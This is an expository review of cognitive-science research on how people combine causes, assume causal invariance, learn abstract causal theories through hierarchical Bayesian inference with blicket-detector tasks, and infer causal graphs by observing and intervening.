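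Answers depended even more on whether people had to predict a mixture's effect or work out the effect of one of its ingredients. In another experiment, 48 students learned that one liquid raised heart rate by 3 and the mixture raised it by 5, then inferred the effect of the other liquid. The answer is 2 if the effects add and 7 if they average. Most students added, even when taste was the cause, and the mean answers were 3.71 for taste and 2.21 for strength. The same students then predicted the effect of mixing the first liquid with a new one that raised heart rate by 9. For taste, their mean answer was 8.21, less than the effect of the new liquid alone, which suggests that many of them now averaged. For strength, it was 11.33, close to the sum of 12.

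Waldmann found an even larger switch when heart rate depended on how much the animals liked coloured half circles. Most students averaged when they predicted the response to a full circle made of two halves, but about 90% added when they worked backwards from the full circle to a half. When the students who had worked backwards later had to combine two halves, most kept adding and only 17% switched to averaging.

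Undoing an average is harder than subtracting, so Waldmann ran two more studies, each with 96 students, in which people marked their answers on a line without numbers. The difference between the two directions shrank but did not disappear. With taste, most people now averaged in both directions. So arithmetic explains at most some of the switch. Waldmann attributes much of the rest to how the problem looks, since people who see a liquid alone and then with something added credit the addition with the difference.

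Griffiths and Tenenbaum's account correctly implies that the rule should depend on what people believe about the domain. But a learner with a settled theory would use the same rule in both directions, since the way two drugs combine does not depend on what the question asks. The students also had no numerical reason to switch, because 2 and 7 are both ordinary values on a 12-point scale. They seem to have only weakly preferred one functional form over another. The direction matters less when people have firm knowledge of the domain. If one glass of water is at 20°C and the mixture is at 26°C, adults can see that the other glass was not at 6°C.

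### What people carry to a new context

With adding and the noisy-OR, each cause works the same way whether or not the other is present. Cheng and her colleagues call this causal invariance, the assumption that a cause keeps its power when the other causes present change. The assumption matters even for a single cause, because the background causes are never exactly the same from one occasion to the next.

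In *When Is a Cause the "Same"?* (2007), Liljeholm and Cheng tested which measure of causal strength people expect to stay the same. One group of 25 students saw allergy patients before and after treatment in two studies from different laboratories. Patients in one study took medicine A, and patients in the other took A and B together.

| Treatment | Headache before | Headache after | ΔP | Causal power |
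|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16/24 | 22/24 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0/24 | 18/24 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The students then said whether B causes headaches. Someone who expects A to have the same ΔP in both studies will think B must have caused the extra headaches in the second study. Someone who expects A to have the same causal power will have no reason to think B causes headaches. Of the 25 students, 18 said that B does not cause headaches. Another 25 students saw two studies in which ΔP was the same but causal power differed, and only five of them said that B does not cause headaches. No question mentioned the strength of A, so the wording could not have steered students towards either measure.

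The before-and-after design made causal power easy to see. Of the patients who started without a headache, 6 of 8 developed one in the first study and 18 of 24 in the second.

A medicine that raises the headache rate from 0 to 75% in one group cannot also raise it by 75 percentage points in a group where two thirds of patients already have headaches, so ΔP must differ between the groups. A learner who relied on ΔP would have to conclude, before running any study, that the medicine works differently in the second group.

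In a second experiment, 30 students saw three studies of a single medicine and judged whether it interacted with something that varied between the studies. ΔP in the three studies was 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for all the students. For half of them, the number of patients with headaches, out of 24, rose from 16 to 22, from 8 to 20 and from 0 to 18, so causal power was always 0.75. For the others, it rose from 0 to 6, from 0 to 12 and from 0 to 18, so causal power varied. Five of the 15 students in the first group thought the medicine interacted with something, compared with 13 of the 15 in the second.

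People could reach the same answers more crudely, by looking only at patients after treatment. Their headache counts were 22, 20 and 18 in one case and 6, 12 and 18 in the other, so the first set varies much less. These two experiments do not exclude this explanation, but Liljeholm and Cheng report the same pattern of judgments with other values of ΔP and causal power, which makes it less likely.

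### Effects that come in degrees

Invariance implies different rules for combining causes, depending on the kind of effect. Two lamps that each cast 1,000 lumens on an area cast 2,000 together if neither changes the other's output. The risks of headache from two medicines do not add in this way, because some patients would have got a headache from either medicine alone. For effects that are either present or absent, invariance gives the noisy-OR.

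Park, McGillivray and colleagues (2022), in *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration*, tested whether people combine causes differently depending on the type of effect. They showed 48 students a patient whose allergic reaction appeared as red dots on the face. In a warm-up, half the students saw the number of dots rise gradually with the amount of pollen. The others saw either no dots or seven, depending on whether the pollen passed a threshold. Both groups then saw the same trials, in which one food produced seven dots and the same food combined with a second one also produced seven.

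If reactions come in degrees, the second food should have added dots if it caused reactions, so it probably has no effect. If a reaction is simply present or absent, the first food could hide the second's effect. Students rated how likely the second food was to cause a reaction by itself at 27 out of 100 when reactions came in degrees and at 40 when they did not. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is modest. The planned comparisons were only narrowly significant on one-tailed tests, and the overall interaction between food and type of reaction was not significant (p = .11). The gradual warm-up also taught students that more pollen means more dots, and they may have assumed that more allergen of any kind does the same.

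In another experiment, twenty students learned that 75% of patients with one protein in their blood had hypertension, as did 75% of patients with another protein. They had seen no patient with both proteins, and were asked how likely such a patient was to have hypertension. Adding the two rates would give 150%, averaging them would give 75%, and the noisy-OR would give 94%. The students' mean estimate was 90%. Someone who reasoned only that the answer must lie between 75% and 100% might give a similar estimate, so the result is stronger evidence against averaging than for the exact noisy-OR formula.

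The students then saw patients with both proteins, of whom only 75% had hypertension. They had also heard that some of the earlier records might contain mistakes. To reconcile the new cases with invariance, they would have had to lower their estimate for each protein to 50%, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. They lowered it from about 77% to 68%. Another group saw hypertension in every patient with either protein alone and in every patient with both. These students did not change their estimates, as the noisy-OR implies. A model that adds strengths predicts that they would lower them.

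People who follow the noisy-OR apparently cannot state it. Park and colleagues asked 31 students about drawing a die from an urn of eight blue and two red dice, then rolling it. All could calculate the probability of drawing a red die and rolling a four, but only 10% could calculate the probability of drawing a red die or rolling a four, which uses the same formula as the noisy-OR.

### Redefining the cause

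Some causes behave differently when combined with others. Park and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that fibre protects against metabolic disease, and then finds that whole fruit lowers blood sugar but juice with the same amount of pulp does not. The person could conclude that fibre works only sometimes. Or they could redefine the cause as intact cell walls, which keep sugar from entering the blood quickly until juicing destroys them. The redefined cause works the same way in both cases and lets the person predict that apple sauce will be as bad as juice. Cheng, in the commentary *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, treats such a failed prediction as the signal to revise the concepts themselves.

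Bye and Cheng (2022), in *Causal Invariance Guides Inference of Empirical Integration Rules*, looked for this kind of revision in 254 people who learned which mineral supplements cause stomachaches. For half of them, certain pairs of supplements caused stomachaches, but no supplement did so alone. These participants then learned that a familiar pair, O and P, was harmless, but that taking O and P with two new supplements, J and K, caused stomachaches. Most said that J and K would cause stomachaches without O and P. After learning that this was true and that J alone was harmless, most said that K alone would be harmless too. Bye and Cheng conclude that people treated J and K as a single cause that acts the same with or without O and P, even though every cause they had met in this setting was an interaction.

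The evidence for this conclusion has two weaknesses. First, only 18 of the 128 people in this group met all the criteria for having learned the pair rule. Of those 18, 14 said that J and K would cause stomachaches, and a larger group that met a looser criterion answered similarly. Second, invariance alone doesn't imply that answer. O and P are harmless together, but O might interact with J, or P with K. Five pairs could explain the stomachaches, and if exactly one of them did and all were equally likely, the probability that it was J and K would be one in five. People must also have assumed that the new supplements worked with each other and not with the old ones.

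*Nodes from Arrows*, a May 2026 talk abstract, develops Liljeholm's proposal that people redefine a cause to preserve invariance. In a task with both independent and interacting causes, transfer tests showed that people revised what they counted as the cause but still expected it to act invariantly. A network model built on this idea predicted their judgments better than associative and Bayesian models did, but the abstract gives no figures to show by how much.

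In Liljeholm's earlier experiment with allergy medicines, *How multiple causes combine*, students became less certain about a medicine's effect right after seeing evidence that it interacted with another. Some students saw 8 of 20 patients develop headaches on a pair of medicines and none of 20 on one of the pair alone, which suggested that the other medicine caused the headaches. They then saw none of 20 patients develop a headache on that other medicine alone. Across this group and another that saw a different interaction, the number answering "can't tell" about the medicine rose from 30 to 68 out of 108. The Bayesian model did not predict this doubt because it treated the new trials simply as direct evidence of the medicine's strength.

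### A belief about the world or a working assumption

Invariance could be a belief that causes usually act independently. Griffiths and Tenenbaum hold a similar view, in which the functional form, or the rule for how causes combine, depends on what a person believes about the mechanism. Like any other belief, invariance would have a prior probability, and experience could make it less probable. Waldmann's students behaved as this view suggests when they stopped adding the causes' effects together because the story was about taste.

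Park and colleagues object that the belief would describe the world poorly. A forest needs rain, sunlight and nitrogen together, and a car accident usually needs several things to go wrong at once. People who learned from experience how causes combine might well come to expect interactions. Whether causes act independently also depends on how people describe them. Gravitational forces add as vectors whatever other bodies are nearby, but Newton had to find a description of motion that made this true.

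On their alternative view, learning needs invariance as a working assumption. People only ever observe the joint result of a cause and its background, so they need one rule to separate the two and another to combine the cause with a new background. A doctor who recorded only the increase of six headaches in Liljeholm and Cheng's first study would expect six among 24 patients who otherwise had none, and on seeing 18 would wrongly conclude that the medicine had changed. Ichien and Cheng argue that people can use their causal beliefs only if they assume that some causes work the same way in new situations as in the ones they learned from. People also need to know what the absence of an interaction would look like before they can recognise one.

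This argument shows that learners need a standard for "no interaction", but not that they must expect causes to meet it. A pharmacist can work out what two drugs would do independently and still bet that they interact. A Bayesian learner who considered several functional forms and gave the noisy-OR a high prior would behave much like someone with a working assumption. The two views differ most clearly when every cause a person has met in some domain interacts with another. A belief in independence should then fade, while a working assumption should persist but apply to pairs instead of single causes. Bye and Cheng designed their experiment for this case, but the other possible pairs make its result hard to interpret.

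The philosopher James Woodward's essay *Invariance* offers a weaker version that both sides could accept. A causal generalisation can be relatively invariant without being anything like a law of nature, so people need only prefer causes that hold up across more circumstances.

Waldmann's students averaged without having seen any interaction, but this fits the working assumption of invariance if people describe the causes by their concentration. Mixing equal amounts of two liquids halves the concentration of each, and if half the concentration has half the effect, the tastes contribute 1.5 and 3.5, which add up to the average of 5. However, if researchers can redescribe any awkward combination in this way, no rule that people use will count against the assumption. What people do after a prediction fails is easier to test. If they hold the assumption, they should look for a better description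 of the cause and not just memorise the exception. The students who answered "can't tell" had done neither, but they could choose only among three answers, none of which let them redefine a medicine.

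## How the prior knowledge is itself learned

Experience can weaken people's belief that causes act independently only if evidence can change the theory behind their inferences. Each calculation so far has started from a given causal theory. Halley needed Newton's physics to interpret three comets, and a child needs to know how a blicket detector behaves to tell from one trial whether a block is a blicket. If people learned these theories from experience, they would seem to need earlier knowledge to learn them, and so on without end.

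Learners need some prior knowledge to infer causes from a few observations. *Acquired Abstract knowledge in causal induction* (Lucas, 2010) shows this by counting the rules that a perfectly reliable machine might follow. If *k* blocks can go on the machine in any combination, there are 2ᵏ combinations, and each might or might not turn it on. That makes 256 possible rules for three blocks and about 18 billion billion for six. A learner who found all these rules equally plausible would have to try every combination, because the results for some combinations would not help predict the results for others. A learner who knew that each block works or fails regardless of the others could test six blocks in six trials.

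### Updating two levels at once

The Bayesian answer to the regress treats the theory as one more unknown. A theory *t* gives each graph *h* a probability, and each graph gives the data D a probability. The probability of the data under a theory is therefore an average over its graphs:

P(D | t) = the sum of P(D | h, t) × P(h | t) over every graph h

Bayes' rule then gives P(t | D), the probability of theory t given the data D, just as it did for graphs. This becomes the learner's prior for theories about new objects. Models with levels of this kind are called hierarchical. A belief at the upper level, about what causal relations of a certain kind are like, is called an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. People learn it from several cases and apply it to new ones. Henderson et al. (2010) apply hierarchical models to scientific theories.

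Suppose there are two kinds of blicket detector. An OR machine needs one blicket to light up, and an AND machine needs two. Either kind lights up on 90% of trials when it has enough blickets on it, and never otherwise. Half of all blocks are blickets, and the learner starts out 90% sure that a new machine is an OR machine. The machine doesn't light up for block *a* or block *c* alone, but it does for the two together.

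On an AND machine, the three results require both blocks to be blickets, which has a prior probability of 1/4, and the machine to work when it should, which has probability 0.9. Their probability is therefore 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. On an OR machine, if only *a* is a blicket, the machine must have failed on one of the two trials where it should have worked, and worked on the other, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability is the same if only *c* is a blicket, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if both are, and zero if neither is. The average over the four graphs is about 0.047.

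The results are therefore 4.8 times as probable on an AND machine as on an OR machine, which raises the probability of an AND machine from 0.10 to 0.35. If the same three trials give the same results again, that probability rises to 0.85, because on an OR machine some blicket would have to have failed twice on its own and worked both times in combination. The probability that *a* is a blicket also rises, from 0.50 to 0.92, so the learner finds out about both the block and the machine from the same six trials.

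The learner now sees three new blocks. Block *d* alone fails to activate the detector in three trials, *e* alone fails in one, and *d* and *f* together activate it in two. The table gives the probability that each block is a blicket.

| What the learner saw before | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| The six trials with *a* and *c* | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Some block working alone | 0.002 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

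Three failures almost rule out *d* on an OR machine, but they are no evidence on an AND machine, where no block works alone. There, the success with *f* proves that *d* is a blicket. The failure of *e* is also uninformative on an AND machine, so *e* stays close to 0.50.

### Adults and the form of a machine

Lucas and Griffiths gave people these same test trials in *Learning the form of causal relationships using hierarchical bayesian models* (2010), which is also a chapter of Lucas's dissertation. In the first experiment, 57 students watched an experimenter put three training blocks on a "blicketosity meter". In one group, no block activated the meter alone, and only *a* and *c* together did. In the second, *a* always activated it. In the third, *a* activated it alone but failed once with another block, as if the meter were unreliable. The experimenter told the students which training blocks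 were blickets, but not how the meter worked.

The students then rated *d*, *e* and *f* from 0 to 10. The average rating of *d* was reliably above 5 after AND training and much lower after OR training. When the students described how the meter worked, 12 of the 13 intelligible answers after AND training included the need for more than one blicket, compared with 7 of 29 in the other two groups.

The model behind these predictions allows for more than two kinds of machine. With *n* blickets on it, the machine lights up with probability

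1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

Here *b* is the number of blickets at which the machine is as likely to light up as not, and *g* measures how reliable the machine is. If *g* is large, a *b* of 0.5 gives an OR machine and a *b* of 1.5 an AND machine. Lucas and Griffiths fitted two numbers to the ratings from all their experiments, and the resulting prior had an average *b* of 0.23, so people strongly expected OR machines.

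The model's mean squared error in the first experiment was 0.38, while any model that did not account for the training would have had an error of at least 3.97. A second experiment, with 102 students, was a harder test because the students had to work out which training blocks were blickets. AND training still raised the ratings of *d*, but by less. The model's error was 0.29, compared with 0.63 for the best model that did not account for the training. So people can learn the form and the graph together, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they can learn the form when they already know the graph.

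People also learned how reliable the machine was. In one group *a* had worked alone on five of six training trials, and in another on one of six. The first group gave *d* an average rating of 1.8 and the second 3.8, as they should if failures are weaker evidence on an unreliable machine.

The students' learning did not carry over freely to other systems. Sixty people read about either the meter or a cat that was frightened by rodents called daxes, and AND training raised the ratings of *d* much more when training and test concerned the same system. It is therefore unlikely that the training had simply made them think of combinations.

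### Children and the AND machine

Adults come to such tasks expecting OR machines. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) found that children learned an unusual rule more easily than adults did. They gave similar training and test trials to four-year-olds and students, and asked whether each block was a blicket. A second experiment included some three- and five-year-olds. The table shows how often each group called *d* a blicket.

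| Experiment and training | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First, AND | 66% | 23% |
| First, OR | 19% | 6% |
| Second, AND | 92% | 25% |
| Second, OR | 32% | 11% |

In the second experiment, with 74 children and 82 adults, the experimenter also asked which blocks would make the machine go. After AND training, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose a single block. The two groups therefore disagreed about how the machine worked, not just about what "blicket" meant. Adults showed the same preference in a task without machines. When 27 other students had to work out which flowers made a toy bear sneeze, none picked the flower that corresponded to *d*.

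Different priors would explain this. The next table repeats the calculation for *a* and *c* for learners who begin with different expectations.

| Initial probability of an OR machine | Probability of an AND machine after three trials | After six trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Someone in the bottom row reasons as well as someone in the top row, and will be right more often if almost all machines are OR machines. When Lucas and colleagues fitted separate priors to the two groups, the adults' prior for *b* had a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, and the children's a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9. The children therefore considered a wider range of rules, without a strong commitment to a different one. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at .93, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems because the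 priors were fitted to the same answers.

Children might instead have the same priors as adults but be more willing to adopt unlikely hypotheses, which would suit a stage of life in which mistakes do little harm. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They suggest looking at how beliefs change from trial to trial, since a learner who explores in this way should also be less influenced by each observation. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* offers the same two explanations for a similar pattern across three kinds of problem.

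Some of the difference between children and adults may have come from children saying yes more often. In the second experiment, 68% of the children with AND training also called *e* a blicket, compared with 11% of the adults. These children were also more likely than adults to say that a block they had never seen tested was a blicket, which the fitted model failed to predict. But they chose *d* more often than the untested block, so a habit of saying yes can't explain everything. The procedures also differed, with children taking part one at a time and adults in groups, on paper.

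The children shared the adults' preference for OR machines to some extent. Without any training, 75% of them called *f* a blicket and only 42% called *d* one, much as they did after OR training. The experiments show that this preference is weaker at four than at twenty, but not when or how it begins.

Gopnik (2017) reported in a talk, *When children are better learners than adults are*, that the pattern also holds for children in Peru and for children in Oakland enrolled in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poorer families. Gopnik co-authored the 2014 study, so this extends the finding to other children but does not independently replicate it. Wente et al. (2017) also describe the ability to infer certain abstract causal relations as declining with age.

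### Choosing what to test

In all these experiments someone else chose the trials. When people choose their own, which tests are worth making depends on how the machine works. Suppose a person has a light and two batteries, each with an even chance of being good. If the light needs only one good battery, testing a single battery gives one bit of information, the amount gained from a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and testing both together gives 0.81 bits. If the light needs two good batteries, testing one gives no information and testing both still gives 0.81 bits.

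Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, let 212 people test blocks on one or two practice machines and then look for the blickets among nine blocks on a new machine. People who had practised on AND machines put more blocks on the new machine in their first test, before they had seen it do anything. People identified the blickets more accurately when the new machine followed the same rule as in practice. A second practice machine did not increase this benefit.

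A second experiment, with 250 people, compared several models of how people choose tests. The new machine had six blocks, so there were 64 possible tests each time. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the tests people chose.

| Model of the learner | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Considers many rules, but forgets the practice machine | .058 |
| Considers many rules and remembers the practice machine | .053 |
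| Picks a test at random | .016 |
| Considers only reliable OR machines | .018 |
| Remembers the practice machine, but tests only to find the blickets | .015 |

The low figures at the bottom are good evidence that people consider other rules and run tests to find out which holds. The evidence that they carry the rule over is mixed. The model that forgets did slightly better on average, but the full model was the best fit for more individuals than any other. Jiang and Lucas suggest that a learner who starts fresh has vague expectations, which fit many different strategies fairly well. Many participants may also have treated the practice machine as a special case.

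### Learning what kinds of things there are

A theory also includes the types of things in a domain, and people can learn these from experience. *Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010) describes a learner who sorts objects into kinds while working out what each object does. In the first experiment, 24 people put identical-looking blocks into a machine and pressed a button. Depending on the condition, the earlier blocks fell into one or two kinds. Then a new block activated the machine on its only trial, and people judged how often it would do so in future.

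| How often the earlier blocks worked | Most likely rate for the new block, according to the model |
|---|---|
| Some never, some half the time | about 50% |
| Some 10% of the time, some 90% | about 90% |
| All 10% of the time | about 10% |

People's ratings peaked in the same places, so people drew three different conclusions from the same single success. In the middle row, the two kinds are equally common, so the probability that a block that has just worked belongs to the stronger kind is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Someone who knew nothing about kinds and thought every strength equally likely would estimate a rate of two thirds in all three cases.

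People did not match the model in one respect. Under the model, those who had seen the 10% and 90% blocks should have expected, before the new block's trial, that it would be either weak or strong, but their ratings showed no sign that they had sorted the blocks into two kinds. Kemp and colleagues report that people did form such kinds in a later experiment that gave them more evidence.

Knowledge of kinds could also mislead people if they forced every new object into a familiar kind. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a new block work on six of seven trials. Their estimates rose faster when the earlier blocks had never worked than when they had worked 10% of the time, even though the machine had lit up less often overall in the first case. A single success is inconsistent with a kind that never works, whereas a 10% block would occasionally produce one. A model that estimated each block's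 strength only from its own record could not predict this difference. A model that treated every new block as a copy of an earlier one could not adjust to the new block.

### The blessing of abstraction

People can become sure of a general theory before they are sure about the particular cases it rests on. Suppose, with the OR and AND machines again, that three blocks each fail alone and then work when all three are on the machine. This is about 12 times as probable on an AND machine as on an OR machine. If the same thing happens with two more sets of three blocks, the ratio is 12 × 12 × 12, or more than 1,700, and a learner who began 90% sure of an OR machine is now more than 99% sure of an AND machine. Yet the learner can't be certain that any particular block is a blicket. The probability for each of the nine is about 0.75, since at least two blocks in every set must be blickets but any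 one of them might not be. The learner is surer about the machine because all 12 trials were evidence about it, whereas each block appeared in only two.

*Learning a Theory of Causality* (Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2010) asks whether a learner could acquire the principles of causal graphs from evidence, as it learns specific causal relations. The study simulates an ideal Bayesian learner and has no human participants. It uses the term "blessing of abstraction" for the finding that a learner can sometimes acquire general principles faster than the specific relations they govern.

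The simulated learner chose among 691 theories, each a combination of up to five laws from a list of 11. In the correct theory, some variables are interventions, which have no causes within the system, directly affect at most one other variable each, and are marked by a visible feature. The list also included false laws, such as that every pair of variables has an arrow between them, or that no pair does. The learner observed 50 systems of four variables, each with 543 possible graphs, and had to infer the theory and the graphs together.

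In most runs, the learner identified the correct theory from fewer than 30 trials per system, before it had worked out most of the graphs. After about 60 trials per system, it was as good at finding the graphs as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. The theory came first because every system provided evidence about it, even though there were more possible theories than graphs. For the same total number of trials, learning was fastest when the trials were spread across many systems and very slow with only five.

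Without any visible feature that picked out interventions, learning was extremely slow. But a feature that marked only half of them was enough, and so were two features that marked a quarter each. Goodman and colleagues suggest that infants might get such clues from the feeling of acting, from an ability to recognise other agents, or from impressions like Michotte's launching effect. They call this position "minimal nativism", meaning that powerful general learning abilities and some simple perceptual aids are built in, but the concept of cause is not.

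### What is left at the top

Each of these models has a top level that the learner does not learn. In Lucas and Griffiths's model, it is the formula for the machine. That formula cannot describe two causes that each work alone but fail together, although Shanks and Darby had found that people can learn such a rule. Kemp and colleagues assume that objects come in kinds and that the learner knows which events might be causes and which might be effects. Goodman and colleagues' simulation assumes that arrows have a direction and form no loops, although Ambuehl and colleagues list the direction of causal dependence among the principles its learner can acquire. The learner instead learns that interventions have a special role.

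So the hierarchy still needs prior knowledge, but the assumptions at the top can be much more general than the knowledge below. For example, the logical language in which Goodman and colleagues wrote their laws could also express theories of social relations, most of which would be useless as theories of causation. They contrast it with universal grammar, the innate knowledge that some linguists attribute to children, which can generate only human languages. But the correct laws were on the list from the beginning, and the data came from systems that obeyed them. The simulation therefore shows that evidence can pick out the right theory from a modest list, but not how an infant would come up with the list.

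Causal invariance could also belong at the top, if Park and colleagues are right that it is a working assumption. The children's acceptance of AND machines is not evidence against this, because they may have treated the pair of blocks as a single cause.

Researchers have often taken the concept of cause to be innate, either because other learning seems to require it or because nobody could say how infants would learn it. The simulation weakens the second reason. Fifty systems with 60 trials each make 3,000 events, which does not seem impossible for a baby to see in its first year, so the concept appearing early would not prove that it is innate. But infants presumably can't compare every theory with every graph, as the simulated learner could.

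Evidence from toddlers fits gradual learning somewhat better. Goodman and colleagues cite Andrew Meltzoff's suggestion that infants at first understand only what they and other agents bring about, and realise at around 18 months that the same relations exist without an agent. Bonawitz and colleagues found that even at 24 months, children were better at judging which actions would produce an effect when an agent was involved, when the objects touched, or when an adult described the events in causal language. An innate concept that children take time to apply could produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, Goodman and colleagues propose giving young children an unfamiliar system whose events fit several graphs, and testing at what age they can use a recognisable intervention to choose among the graphs.

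## Where people depart from the Bayesian model

Like infants, adults can't compare every theory with every graph, and their judgments differ from an ideal learner's in ways that recur across experiments. Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept that people sometimes miss useful causal connections and sometimes see connections that do not exist. Causal illusions are one such departure. Others appear when people have to infer a graph from data, and even when an experimenter has told them the graph.

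### Choosing among graphs

In *Learning Causal Structure*, Lagnado and Sloman (2002) asked 33 students to imagine they were engineers testing a rocket. On each of 50 tests, the students saw whether the temperature and the pressure were high or low, and then whether the rocket launched. The data came from a causal chain in which high temperature produced high pressure 80% of the time and high pressure launched the rocket 80% of the time. Neither high pressure nor a launch happened without its cause.

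| Temperature | Pressure | Launched | Did not launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 16 | 4 |
| high | low | 0 | 5 |
| low | high | 0 | 0 |
| low | low | 0 | 25 |

The students then chose among five graphs: two chains, two common causes and a common effect. They overwhelmingly chose the common effect, in which temperature and pressure were independent causes of the launch. The launches alone fit that graph, because the rocket launched only when both variables were high. But pressure was high in 20 of the 25 tests with high temperature and in none of the others, so the two can't be independent. Even with each graph's probabilities set to fit the data as well as possible, the 50 tests are about 1.5 billion times as probable under the chain as under the common effect. The students had heard that earlier tests identified temperature and pressure as relevant to the launch, and perhaps they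 only looked for what predicted a launch.

The same students also ran 50 tests on a similar system in which they could set one of the two variables themselves. They now chose the correct chain more often than any other graph, although their choices as a group did not differ reliably from guessing. They also understood the chain's implications better. Once the pressure is known, knowing the temperature should not change the probability of a launch, and 19 of the 33 students gave equal probabilities with and without the temperature. Only eight had done so after watching.

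Researchers disagree about how badly people do when they only watch. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) again found that people who intervened chose better than people who observed. Ambuehl and colleagues describe its observers as no better than chance at picking one of five graphs after 50 trials. But *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, by Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, cites it among papers in which people beat chance but fell well short of an ideal learner. The summaries may describe different groups, since the 2004 paper contains four studies. Scoring at chance also doesn't necessarily mean guessing. The students in 2002 agreed with one another on a graph that the data ruled out, which is harder to reconcile with Bayesian learning than guessing would be.

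People do much better in other conditions. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, showed 105 people computer chips with three components and two possible wiring diagrams. People could switch on any component and watch what else came on. They picked the right diagram 87% of the time, after an average of 1.6 tests. This doesn't mean that intervening raises accuracy from 20% to 87%, because guessing between two diagrams would give 50%, the links worked 80% of the time, and no component ever came on by itself.

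People do not always choose the most informative test. Suppose the two possible diagrams are a chain from A to B to C and a common cause in which A acts on both B and C. Switching on A will usually turn on both B and C under either diagram, so an ideal learner would pick the right diagram only 58% of the time. Switching on B turns on C 80% of the time in the chain and never in the common cause, so the learner would be right 90% of the time. A person who wants to see a diagram "work" will still start with A. Coenen and colleagues found that people's choices combined this habit, which they call positive testing, with a search for information. In a second experiment, people relied less on positive testing after practising on problems where it worked badly, so it is not a fixed bias.

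### What makes a graph easier to find

Intervening gives people better information than watching does, and it also gives them a timing cue, because whatever changes just after they act is probably an effect of the action. Lagnado and Sloman's 2004 experiments ruled out differences in information as the reason interveners did better, and the last experiment supported the timing cue as the explanation. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, found that people also learn a causal relation faster when the delay between cause and effect varies less, and argues that short delays help only because they tend to vary less than long ones.

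Noise makes learning harder. Bramley and colleagues had 120 people work out the arrows among three or four components by running six or eight tests. For each pair of components, they chose between an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no arrow, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| True graph | Pairs correct, three components | Pairs correct, four components |
|---|---|---|
| One arrow | 57% | 56% |
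| Common cause | 56% | 58% |
| Chain | 51% | 48% |
| Common effect | 60% | 57% |
| Every pair joined | 55% | 49% |

People did better than chance but worse than an ideal learner who saw the same tests. Accuracy fell when components came on by themselves more often, because each accidental activation looks like an effect of whatever the person has just switched on. Weaker links did not reliably lower accuracy.

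According to Ambuehl and colleagues, people also do better when each effect has few causes and when they have strong prior knowledge of the domain, as with the blicket detector. Paying people more doesn't seem to help. Ambuehl and Thysen asked people to reject incorrect causal models by checking them against charts of the data. Three fifths did so consistently, and tripling the payment, to as much as $90, made no difference. Spreading the learning over days or weeks doesn't usually change the overall pattern of results either.

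### Building a graph link by link

In the table, people did worst on chains. Philip Fernbach and Steven Sloman had noticed in 2009 that people tend to add an arrow from the first variable in a chain straight to the last. They proposed that people learn locally, looking at one pair of variables at a time and ignoring the rest of the graph.

Suppose A causes B and B causes C, each arrow works 80% of the time, and any component comes on by itself 10% of the time. When a person switches on A, C lights up in 69% of tests. Someone who looks only at A and C sees a strong relation and draws an arrow from A to C. Bramley and colleagues describe a simple rule in which, after each test, a person draws an arrow from whatever they switched on to everything that lit up, and erases any arrow to a component that stayed off. The rule requires almost no memory, and the latest test counts most because it overwrites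 earlier ones.

Their own model keeps more of the Bayesian calculation. They named it after the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, able to replace one beam at a time but never to start over. The learner holds a single graph and proceeds as follows.

1. Run a test and add its result to the results collected since the graph last changed.
2. Pick one pair of variables and reconsider it, keeping the rest of the graph as it is. The options are an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no arrow, and the learner chooses among them according to how well each explains the recent results.
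3. Repeat this for a few pairs, then stop.
4. If the graph has changed, forget the results and start collecting again.

The order in which the learner considers the pairs can change the answer. Suppose the learner in the chain example has drawn only the arrow from A to B, switches on A, and sees B and C light up. If the learner reconsiders A and C first, an arrow from A gives C a probability of 0.82 of lighting up, while the other two options give it 0.1. The learner therefore adds the spurious arrow with probability 0.82/1.02, or 0.80. If the learner starts with B and C, they will probably draw the correct arrow from B to C, which helps explain why C lit up. After drawing it, they add the spurious arrow from A to C with probability 0.54.

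To find out whether there is a direct arrow from A to C, the learner has to switch on A while holding B off. C would then light up 82% of the time if the arrow exists and 10% if it doesn't. A learner has a reason to hold B off only if they already believe in the arrows from A to B and from B to C. Bramley and colleagues found that people often failed to run this test.

The model also predicts that people's graphs should change little from one test to the next, and they did. With three components, people changed 0.92 of the three pairs between judgments on average, while a learner who drew a new graph from the Bayesian posterior each time would have changed 1.47. That comparison is slightly unfair to the Bayesian account, because a learner who reported the single most probable graph each time would presumably change less. The simulated link editor changed only 0.50, so people's graphs were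 less stable than the model predicts. Some of the extra changes probably came from inattention, because the people who did better also changed less.

When Bramley and colleagues fitted the models to individuals, the link editor fit best overall, but the simple rule also fit well, and different people seemed to use different methods. In another experiment, 111 students predicted the result of each test before seeing it. Their predictions matched the graph they had just drawn better than they matched an average over all the graphs, though these effects were small.

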